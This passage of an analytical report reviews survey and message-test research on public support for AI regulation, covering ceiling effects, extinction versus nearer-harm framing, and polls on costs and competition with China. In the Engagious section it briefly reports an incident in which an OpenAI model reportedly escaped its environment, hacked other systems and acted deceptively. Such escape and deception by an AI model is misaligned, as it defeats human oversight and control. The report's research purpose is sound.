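Yet the warning had almost no effect on how much parents would pay for an AI subscription for their own child. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that parents feared their child would fall behind classmates who used AI, even if they would have liked a ban for everyone. A stronger warning in a later experiment reduced what parents would pay, but they still offered more when they thought that more of their child's peers used AI. Continued use of AI is therefore not evidence that people oppose restrictions on it.

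Two experiments may provide more direct evidence on regulation. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment on a representative American sample. It randomly varied the content and source of media messages about racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models, and measured support for policies to regulate AI. Mitts and Raviv do not appear to have published the results. The other experiment, registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* and scheduled for June 2026, was designed to test how videos affect several outcomes, including support for AI regulation.

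### Why popular rules are hard to make more popular

A message cannot do much to raise support for a rule that most people already favour. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. If 86% support a rule, as in Quinnipiac's question on independent safety standards, a message could add at most 14 percentage points, and the remaining 14% may be the hardest people to persuade. On a seven-point scale, someone who has already chosen the top answer cannot register any increase in support.

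Suppose a message persuades one in five of the people who do not yet support a rule and loses no existing supporters. Both the gain in support and the number of participants an experiment needs for an 80% chance of detecting that gain depend on how popular the rule already was.

| Support without the message | Support with the message | Gain | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 55% | 11 points | About 310 |
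| 64% | 71% | 7 points | About 660 |
| 86% | 89% | 3 points | About 2,200 |

The message is equally persuasive in all three cases, but an experiment with 500 people per group would reach an 80% chance of detecting the effect only in the first, and would probably miss it in the third. Researchers who found no significant effect on a very popular rule could wrongly conclude that the message had failed. This is a risk for research on AI oversight, since the AI Policy Institute found majority support in all eight of its questions about it.

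The first two rows of the table start from the levels of support in the studies of parents and of politicians' statements. The two messages were about equally persuasive relative to the number of people who did not already agree, although the warning to parents produced about twice the gain in percentage points. The warning raised support for a ban on student use by 13 points, which equals about 23% of the parents who did not already want a ban. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, which equals about 19% of the people who did not already want intervention. The comparison is rough because the questions and the people were so different.

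Prior beliefs can limit a message's effect in a similar way, because people who already agree with the message have less room to change their views. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic about AI, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among those who were initially optimistic.

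However, ceiling effects can't explain all of the small effects on policy. Because 64% favoured intervention, the optimistic statement had more room to lower support than the pessimistic one had to raise it, yet it had the smaller effect. In the environmental experiment, support for regulation averaged about 42 on a scale up to 100, so most people could probably have moved further than they did. The messages may not have given people much reason to change their minds about regulation.

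Researchers can give a message more room to raise support by asking questions that fewer people agree with, such as whether a rule should take priority over other issues, or whether people would still support it if it delayed useful products.

A sample can also be too small to detect even a large effect. In two experiments described on an online forum, 39 and 40 Americans did exercises meant to raise support for international cooperation on AI, and neither exercise had a significant effect. Support had little room to rise, because average agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI was already above 6 on a seven-point scale. But even with more room, comparing two groups of 20 people gives a margin of error of about 31 percentage points on a question that splits opinion evenly. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group, about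 twenty times as many, to have a good chance of detecting a small effect.

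## Message tests on extinction and nearer harms

Some campaigners warn the public that AI could cause extinction or escape human control, while others warn about harm to jobs, children or privacy. Researchers could test whether the first kind of warning wins less support for oversight by randomly assigning people to read about extinction, read about nearer harms or read nothing, and then asking everyone about the same rule. The closest evidence would be the policy results that Hoes and Gilardi left out of their article on a May 2024 experiment. Most other studies measured something else, such as which message people found most compelling, so they provide only indirect evidence.

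### Jobs first, extinction last

The strongest case against talking about extinction comes from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that the foundation tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans from online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk of AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe).

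In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. Their best result was fourth place out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages against one another but cannot show whether any of them works. Some theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages had raised support for safety tests or none had. The random selection made the ranking fairer, because no message was always shown with weaker ones. But everyone saw messages from across the six themes, so there was no group that read only about extinction and no control group that read no messages. The respondents also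 didn't say whether they supported any form of oversight.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, but they measured only which messages people picked. Their focus groups give a reason to doubt that people would act on the messages they pick. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

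The ranking doesn't divide neatly into near and distant harms either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health, although an AI-assisted attack with such weapons would be a catastrophe and inequality is already part of everyday life. With only three messages per theme, a single message can change a theme's position. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. People picked the other two as best about as often as they picked them as worst. A better-written message about extinction might have done better too, though the theme was far down the ranking.

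Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages are weak for three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these explanations applies to AI. The first explanation also fits their results poorly, because weapons of mass destruction are a reminder of death as well.

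They also point to Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero when leading researchers and executives signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, but rose in August 2025 during news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots. This suggests that a concrete tragedy draws more attention than an expert warning. But people who search for a topic after a news story may not support a new law, and may lose interest within weeks.

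### Ratings while people listened

In a British study, people rated an argument about long-term risk poorly while listening to it, but more favourably afterwards. *UK Compass*, by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, used a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults from November and December 2025. The survey included a dial test, in which respondents heard recordings of five messages in random order and moved a slider to show how persuasive they found each one from moment to moment. The slider ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50. After each message, they also gave it an overall rating.

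| Message | What it called for | Score after 10 seconds | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Consent and payment before AI companies use people's work | 61.8 | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Workers | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Long-term | Human control of AI, and safeguards built now | 53.9 | Above 67.1 |
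| Innovation and growth | A flexible approach with clear, risk-based rules | 62.5 | 67.1 |

The long-term message started weakest and was still lowest at the end of the recording, at 66.1, but the innovation message came last in the overall ratings. The long-term message's improvement was especially large among "Alarmed Populists", the roughly one-fifth of the public who are very worried about AI and have little trust in government. They were among the listeners who responded least to it at first, but they rated it 77 afterwards, close to the 79 they gave the regulator and workers messages.

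*UK Compass* concludes that arguments about long-term risk fail to reach people who don't already follow the technology. That may be true of a radio advertisement, which has only a few seconds to hold attention, but it is less convincing for a policy debate in which people have time to think.

A low score on the dial is also hard to interpret. Some groups' scores fell below 50 when the workers message described companies replacing British workers with AI. *UK Compass* takes this as a sign that the passage worked, because listeners disliked the prospect it described. It treats low scores for the long-term message as a failure to persuade. Either reading could be right, but some listeners may have lowered the slider because they disliked the idea of runaway AI, as others did when they heard about lost jobs.

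The messages differed in their proposals as well as in the dangers they described. Scores for the regulator message rose by 11 to 18 points in every group as the speaker began describing the regulator's legal powers. The long-term message called only for "safeguards" and human control. It might have scored much higher if it had proposed the same regulator with the same power to switch off unsafe systems. The test therefore can't show whether people disliked long-term arguments or preferred specific remedies.

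In focus groups the following April, some participants rejected the idea of losing control of AI. One called it "scaremongering" and compared it to the fears about computers before the year 2000, and another said that people could simply pull the plug. These comments show which objections a campaign would have to answer, but the five groups had only 48 participants in total, too few to show how common those objections are.

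### A real incident and a rewritten script

American focus groups suggest that evidence of a real incident can make catastrophic risk seem more plausible. The research company Engagious held dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, in one round in late July 2026 and another in August. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't give the number of participants or the source of funding.

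The script began with present problems, such as job losses, harm to children and threats to privacy, before moving on to catastrophic risks and then to six proposals:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
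- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

In the first round, participants supported these measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This may be partly because they had just heard about several present-day problems, and some of the measures, such as a say over data centres, have little to do with catastrophe. Still, the result suggests that a campaign can win support for testing or incident reports without first convincing people that AI could kill everyone.

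The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Engagious's summary, an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

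The incident may well have caused that change, but Engagious rewrote other parts of the script too. The new version acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction or a Hollywood film, which may have made sceptics more receptive. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which participants who used AI didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. If the second round had new participants, they may have been easier to persuade.

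Like the FrameWorks Institute's group discussions, these sessions can't show how many other people would react the same way. Engagious also tested only scripts that started with present problems, so its results don't show whether starting with catastrophe would have done worse.

The summary reports that the incident had a "sizable persuasive effect" on whether people found catastrophic risks plausible. It does not show that the incident raised support for any of the six measures, and support had not depended on that belief in the first round. A frightening example might still make people care more about the issue or accept higher costs, but the summary does not report either effect.

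Conservatives in both rounds were more receptive to the specific measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. The two also differ in substance, since "more regulation" could include rules that these participants would oppose, whereas a kill switch is a single requirement with an obvious purpose. Some liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently.

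Engagious also played participants a script that opposed regulation and promised great advances in health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of its claims. But Engagious describes the arguments as weak, and a well-funded industry campaign would probably test its arguments first and drop the ones that nobody believed.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Two randomised studies found little sign that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI already does. Some critics argue that it does, and if they are right, a campaign about extinction could reduce support for rules on bias or privacy.

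Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and asked about half of them how far they agreed with several statements about AI. Everyone in that half rated the statements that AI poses significant danger and that companies should speed up AI development. They also rated one of two randomly assigned versions of a statement on AI ethics. One version expressed concern about problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations, and the other gave these problems priority over more speculative harms.

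| Statement | Average agreement, from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|
| Ethics | 1.4 |
| Significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculative harms | 1.0 |
| Faster AI development | −0.3 |

Playing down speculative risks therefore lowered the ethics statement's score by about 0.4 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference. With roughly 1,400 people per version, the margin of error before weighting would have been at most about 0.2 points, even if answers had been as spread out as the scale allows. Some people may have disliked the dismissal of severe risks, and others may have disliked being asked to rank one problem above another.

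People who agreed with one statement about risk also tended to agree with the others. They were less likely to agree with faster development, which suggests they weren't simply agreeing with every statement. Rethink Priorities concludes that much of the public worries about both extinction and nearer harms, unlike advocates who specialise in one and sometimes disparage the other. The statements described problems and priorities, so the results don't show how wording about either kind of harm would affect support for a particular rule.

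Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument directly. In three experiments between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific. Some read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ more in content than in tone.

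The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effects on people's views of immediate harms were inconsistent. In the second experiment, people who read about existential threats rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is consistent with the distraction argument, but the result fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests.

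The third experiment did not confirm the distraction effect. The estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, and the p-value Hoes and Gilardi report implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small effect is still possible, but one as large as in the second experiment is unlikely. People thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

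This was the effect of reading a few headlines once. Years of news coverage about extinction could still reduce coverage of bias, and politicians have limited time even if voters can worry about several things at once.

### An audience that came to hear about extinction

People who chose to attend a talk about extinction became more worried about it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

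About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, they put the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity at an average of 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it.

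The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of about two people. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. Because overall agreement had so little room to rise, strength of agreement was the better measure.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and half of those present didn't complete both surveys. There was no comparison group. Even anonymously, respondents may have felt some pressure to give the answer the speaker would like, and he was one of the two researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Their results show that concern can rise among interested people after an hour of argument and discussion, but the surveys didn't cover any law or form of oversight.

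In a pilot experiment, Noah Wilson did ask about regulation, after participants had spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Of the participants, 79% said they were more concerned about those risks and 80% said they were more supportive of federal AI regulation. But people are poor judges of how much a text has changed their minds, and those who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher expects. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence that the material raised support, and it doesn't show whether three minutes of material about jobs would have raised support more or less.

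### Quotations, billionaires and penalties

The Institute for Family Studies tested real political rhetoric in the same survey as its experiment on candidates and preemption. The survey covered almost 6,200 Americans, with extra samples in six states. Voters rated five anonymous quotations, shown in random order (Toscano and Stone, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, January 2026).

| Speaker, whose name voters did not see | Main claim | Agreed |
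|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and empowers an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser | The US must cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

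The quotation about working people was more popular than any of the three in favour of AI, but much less popular than the pope's. This counts against the view that concrete threats always persuade best, since the pope spoke about justice, solidarity and reverence for life. His statement was also the easiest to accept, because a person can want developers to have good morals without believing that AI is dangerous or that the government should do anything. None of the five speakers mentioned extinction or loss of control, so we can't tell from the ratings how such a warning would compare.

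*UK Compass* found majority support for another message criticizing elites. 63.5% of respondents preferred to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires", while 27.1% preferred to "encourage and support business and engineers to drive growth". Reining in billionaires was the more popular option among people who intended to vote Green (90% to 6%) and among supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK (55% to 34%), while Conservatives were almost evenly split. *UK Compass* recommends that campaigners present AI regulation as a way to restrain billionaire technology owners, and calls this the only frame it tested that unites Green and Reform voters.

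The recommendation goes further than the evidence. Neither option, as *UK Compass* quotes them, mentions AI or regulation. Someone could want higher taxes on billionaires and have no view about safety tests. The question was also separate from the dial test, so "billionaire power" was not tested against the message about long-term risk.

Two other questions in the British survey come closer to the choice campaigners face. In each, people chose between an argument for innovation and an argument for regulation, which was based on wealth in one question and on an AI takeover in the other. Both arguments for regulation won easily, and among the most populist groups the takeover argument did slightly better than the wealth argument. So people who had responded weakly to the long-term message on the dial were quite willing to choose regulation when the reason was a takeover. Many of them probably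 wanted regulation whatever the reason, since both arguments for it won by a wide margin against an argument for innovation.

The Institute for Family Studies also asked which harms should lead to "major financial fines or penalties" for AI companies. Support was about the same whether an AI system convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide (70%), gave instructions to a terrorist (70%) or went rogue and shut down a power plant (69%). Support was lower for a major error in a legal case (58%) and for incorrect help with a student's work (43%). Voters seem to have cared more about how serious the harm was than about how familiar it was.

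For these questions, people had to suppose that the harm had already happened. Someone who thinks a rogue AI is pure fantasy could still want its maker to pay if one ever shut down a power plant. Toscano and Stone's figures therefore don't show that a warning about rogue AI is as persuasive as a story about a teenager, though they do suggest that many people would accept a rule that covers both. A power plant shutdown is also far less severe than extinction, against which fines after the event would be of little use.

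### Where the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because researchers measured different things. The Seismic Foundation found that people preferred messages about jobs to messages about extinction, while Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction raised belief in the danger. The same person may believe a warning about extinction and still find one about jobs more compelling. Engagious's first round and the questions on penalties measured support for rules, which can be high even among people who find catastrophe implausible.

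Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages do badly because people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants, who had not chosen to read about extinction, took the danger more seriously after seeing headlines about it. Some may have dismissed the headlines despite the average increase in concern, but they can't have been typical. A simpler explanation is that people accept the danger as possible but think other problems are more likely, which is how participants in those experiments rated them.

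The British survey's results conflict in a similar way. The dial readings suggest that populist voters are unmoved by long-term risk, while the ratings afterwards and the question on a takeover suggest that they find it about as persuasive as most other arguments. The dial may be the better guide for an advertisement, but the later answers probably matter more for a referendum or a long campaign.

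The date of each test may matter too. The Seismic Foundation and *UK Compass* collected their survey data in late 2025, months before the incident that horrified Engagious's participants. If such incidents make loss of control seem less like science fiction, a message that ranked last in October 2025 might do better now.

Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment could provide a more direct answer for 2024. It had 3,000 participants, or about 750 in each of four groups if the groups were equal, so the margin of error on the difference in support for a rule between two groups would be about 5 points. Repeating the experiment today, with one specific rule and a fifth group that reads about a real incident, would show whether warnings of extinction now win less support than warnings about nearer harms.

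## Support when costs and counterarguments are stated

Most message tests present only one side's arguments. Opponents of a real AI oversight bill, some with large advertising budgets, would tell voters that it would slow innovation or help China, and its supporters would have to defend it against those claims. If a favorable description won 70% support but one sentence from an opponent cut that to 45%, the description would be of little use to supporters. Several pollsters have therefore told people about the possible downsides of oversight, or its critics' arguments, before asking whether they support it.

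### When people hear both sides

Early framing experiments usually gave each participant one argument. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected that people seldom hear only one side in politics. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), they asked people about government spending on the poor and about a rally by an extremist group. Some people heard an argument for one side, such as free speech, some heard one for the other, such as public safety, and some heard both. Hearing a single argument moved people towards that side, while those who heard both gave answers that better fitted their general political values.

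Hearing arguments from both sides does not always cancel the effect of framing, however. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested arguments about limits on urban growth and about an extremist rally, after having other people rate each argument's strength. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out, but a strong argument beat a weak one even when participants saw the weak one more often. A proposal that keeps its support after a weak objection might therefore still lose support after a strong one. The anti-regulation script that Engagious played to its focus groups may have been a weak objection, since participants disbelieved many of its claims.

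Timing also matters, because the effect of a message can fade within days. In Druckman and Kjersten Nelson's experiment on campaign finance (2003), the effect of reading one side's article had disappeared ten days later. Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) varied the order and spacing of competing messages. Messages that arrived together cancelled each other out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to keep the opinion they had formed.

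These experiments were not about AI, but they suggest a limitation of all the surveys that follow. Arguments tend to cancel out when respondents read both sides on one screen and answer immediately, but they may not for a voter who heard the case for safety tests in May and sees an industry advertisement in late October. Support that holds up in a survey could still fall before the vote, or recover afterwards if supporters speak last.

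### The Maryland consultations

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presents both sides most thoroughly. In what it calls a policymaking simulation, respondents read a briefing and rate arguments for and against a proposal before saying whether they favour it. The program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* contains the full questionnaire for a survey of about 20 minutes, taken by 1,202 adults from opt-in panels in July and August 2025. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that experts on each side of the debate reviewed the text.

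Three of the proposals concerned AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage:

- **Pre-testing.** A program would have to pass tests for legal compliance, security and bias before general use. The government or an independent third party would run the tests.
- **Audits.** The government could test programs already in use and make companies fix any problems.
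- **Disclosure.** Companies would have to tell the government, on request, what data they had used to train a program and how they had obtained it.

The table shows the share of people who found each side's arguments very or somewhat convincing, given as a range, followed by final support. The last column comes from the Program's first survey, of 3,610 registered voters in February 2024.

| Proposal | Convinced by arguments for | Convinced by arguments against | Final support, 2025 | Final support, 2024 |
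|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-testing | 77–84% | 59–69% | 79% | 81% |
| Audits | No arguments given | No arguments given | 78% | 77% |
| Disclosure | 78–80% | 59–66% | 74% | 72% |

The most successful argument against pre-testing was that it would give federal bureaucrats "excessive power" and let them insert their own bias, which 69% of respondents found convincing. Only 20% opposed pre-testing in the end, so at least about half of the sample must have found that argument convincing and still supported the proposal. They seem to have thought the case for pre-testing was stronger. Between 33% and 47% called each argument for it "very convincing", compared with 19% to 25% for each argument against.

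On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated pre-testing above 5, so at least 9 of the 79 percentage points of support came from people who found it no better than tolerable. Independents were much less supportive than members of either party, with 63% in favour. For nine of the ten arguments about pre-testing, including most of those against it, they were also the group least likely to find the argument convincing.

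Opponents had the last word on both pre-testing and disclosure, which should, if anything, have helped them. But supporters could cite a state system that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and insurers whose software rejected valid claims. No argument against pre-testing described a comparable case, such as a useful medical tool that reached patients a year late. The briefing also compared pre-testing with the testing of new drugs before presenting either side's arguments.

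More seriously, the survey did not include the objection that opponents of regulation now use most. The Program's press release begins with the White House's view that regulation would stop the United States from dominating AI. Yet none of the seven arguments against pre-testing and disclosure was about China or any other competitor. The objections were slower innovation, higher prices, leaked data and overbearing officials. The survey is good evidence that these particular objections do not defeat the proposals among people who read both sides.

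The Program's survey can't show how much the objections reduced support, because it had no control group that answered without reading them. Support for audits was almost the same as for pre-testing, even though respondents read no arguments specifically about audits. This could mean that the arguments on both sides had little net effect, but respondents had just read ten arguments about pre-testing, most of which apply equally well to audits.

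### Two accounts of the Fathom survey

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, stated costs more briefly but also made people choose between goals. Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online for Fathom between 29 January and 4 February 2026, and Fathom released the results in March. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, respondents rated the importance of twenty principles for a good future with AI, then rated principles with a cost attached, and finally chose between principles that might conflict.

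Fathom's *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* reports that support for the most popular principles "barely moved" when the question stated a cost. It found that 87% of respondents still considered accountability important "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and 86% said the same of trust and verification "even if it slows innovation".

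The same people had rated the principles without the costs a few minutes earlier, and may not have wanted to contradict themselves. Total importance also doesn't register some drops in support, since it still counts someone who moves from "very important" to "somewhat important." The first cost would hardly trouble most respondents, because liability for the harm a company causes is close to what accountability means. A person who wants accountability may want companies to face that "risk."

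The forced choices produced much narrower margins. International coordination on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, beat full American control of the country's own AI path by only 49% to 41%. At this sample size, the margin of error on that 8-point lead is about 4 points before weighting, so coordination was probably ahead, but without a clear majority. Public AI infrastructure beat private companies by 50% to 37%, and shared decision-making beat leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%.

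Child safety shows the difference between the methods most clearly. It was the top principle, with 90% rating it "very important". But Fathom reports that the public split when asked to choose between verifying products before launch and releasing them sooner with continued monitoring. Because the second option also offers children some protection, people who strongly agree on the goal can disagree about the rule. A campaign for pre-launch checks could not safely assume that the 90% would support it.

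Axios' headline, *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, was gloomier than Fathom's press release, which emphasised "durable, bipartisan demand" for governance. The data support both descriptions. Fathom's release focused on accountability and verification, which kept their high ratings. Axios gave more weight to international cooperation, where support fell from 47% to 34% if it would require the United States to cede control. Fathom's report makes the same point in its second main finding, under the heading "Consensus breaks where competitiveness is at risk".

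Each organisation also had a reason for its emphasis. Fathom takes no money from corporations, but it publicised the survey while state lawmakers were considering bills on independent verification, and its release drew attention to those bills. Axios had an exclusive story to promote, and conflict makes a better headline than agreement. Axios doesn't specify whether the 47% and 34% include everyone who called cooperation important or only those who called it very important. If the figures include only those who called it very important, some of the 13-point difference may come from people who still favoured cooperation but less strongly.

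Fathom's own "sharpest example" contrasts the 83% who supported slowing AGI until people understand the risks better with the near-even split over international coordination to manage the slowdown. Because these are different proposals, the gap does not show that support for a slowdown fell once people saw its drawbacks. A person could want American companies to slow down under American law without wanting to involve other governments.

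### The price of a lead over China

Fathom's results suggest that competition with other countries is the most damaging objection to AI oversight. Change Research put that objection to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China".

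That is the pollster's summary of the downside, and Swartz's article gives neither the exact question nor the percentages. The majority might have been 51% or 70%, which would have very different implications for a campaign. The word "potentially" also lets respondents hope that the downside will never happen.

Republicans may have been more sensitive to this trade-off than to a milder one. In a Change Research survey in March 2025, majorities in both parties preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. For 2026, Swartz reports only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, so support may have been below half. But the surveys were more than a year apart, and the Trump administration had argued against strict regulation in between.

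Other pollsters have posed similar choices. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project that named a drawback of each option. Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between caution and speed. America's New Majority Project asked about limits on AI twice, the second time after respondents had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader.

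| Pollster | For caution or rules | For speed |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules: 9% |
| Fox News | A careful approach, to manage risks to the country: about 80% | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| America's New Majority Project | Policies that limit AI development: 50% | Policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible: 33% |

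Large majorities chose the cautious option in the Gallup and Fox News surveys, but that option committed them to little. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, which someone who thinks the current rules are enough could support. Fox News asked about a "careful approach", which a company could adopt voluntarily without any law.

The third survey is the most useful of these because it measured a change. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, from 19% to 33%, after people considered the Chinese threat. That is about three times the shift TechNet got from a series of arguments against state laws. There was no comparison group, so being asked twice may explain part of the rise, and the survey predates much of the recent progress in AI. Those who preferred limits still outnumbered those who preferred speed. The argument about China appears able to change the minds of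 a substantial minority, which would be enough to defeat a proposal with 55% support but perhaps not one with 80%.

Domestic oversight kept majority support in nearly all of these tests. Majorities backed Maryland's proposals on testing, audits and disclosure, Fathom's principles of verification and accountability, and the stricter rules in Change Research's poll. The AI Policy Institute's forced choices, several of which included an argument against regulation, are consistent with this. Support was weakest in the New Majority result, at exactly half.

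### A cost named and a cost felt

These majorities would be more reassuring if respondents had believed that the United States had a lead to lose, but many may not have. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, only 12% of adults thought their country was more advanced than China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought the two were level, and 33% were not sure. Someone who thinks China is ahead could easily accept "ceding the lead", because on that view China already has it. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to think the United States was ahead (9% versus 17%), which may help explain why they worried less about losing the lead.

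Indifference to the AI race with China is a less likely explanation. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans care strongly about keeping an edge over China, and Change Research found majority support in 2025 for maintaining the American lead and slowing China down. People who want the United States to win the race can still doubt that a safety test would cause it to lose.

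That matters because an opponent's campaign would try to remove the doubt. Suppose a stated cost has no effect on people who disbelieve it. Then:

fall in support = share who believe the cost × fall among those who believe it

If a survey mentions a cost and support drops by 3 points, but only a quarter of respondents believe the cost is real, support must have fallen by 12 points among those believers. If advertising later convinces three-quarters of the public, and the new believers react the same way, support would fall by 9 points in total. A proposal that began at 79% would still have 70%, but one that began at 55% would look safe in the survey, at 52%, and then lose with 46%.

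Pollsters could ask respondents, after they have said whether they support a proposal, how likely they think the stated cost is. None of the surveys described here reports such a question, so the small effects of the cost clauses could mean either that people weighed the cost and accepted it or that they never took it seriously.

Support also depends on who bears the loss. "Slows innovation" and "liability risks for companies" describe losses to somebody else or to everyone in general. Respondents would find it harder to dismiss an extra $10 a month for an AI subscription, or a six-month wait for a tool that detects cancer. Axios mentions that Fathom also tested higher costs for taxpayers but doesn't give the result. Even a question with an exact price could overstate support, because respondents don't have to pay it. Environmental economists have long found that people tend to promise more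 in hypothetical questions than they pay when the money is real.

Respondents who discount a cost are not necessarily mistaken. People disagree about whether testing would slow American companies by a week or a year, and about whether China would benefit. Telling respondents that "this would put China ahead" presents an opponent's forecast as fact, and so could understate support among people who would have good reason to reject it. The fairest wording would name the cost, indicate its likely size, and attribute the claim to those who make it.

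### Agreements with other countries

International coordination is the proposal that most clearly had trouble winning a majority, both in Fathom's polling and in a Fox News poll. In May 2026, Fox News found that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. The poll drew its 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file, so the near-tie is unlikely to result from the use of opt-in panels. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose independence. Fathom also found that Republicans were the only group to prefer national control.

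The Maryland surveys found far more support. In February 2024, three-quarters of voters wanted the United States to work towards an international organisation with intrusive powers to monitor and regulate large AI projects. The Program compared this organisation to the agency that oversees nuclear energy. In 2025, 74% of adults favoured a treaty against weapons that can fire without a human decision, under which a United Nations agency would inspect members' weapons systems, including American ones.

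The treaty question did include an objection about competition, which was that countries and terrorist groups outside the treaty would gain an advantage and that "we should not tie our arm behind our back". Sixty percent found this argument convincing, but most people still wanted the treaty.

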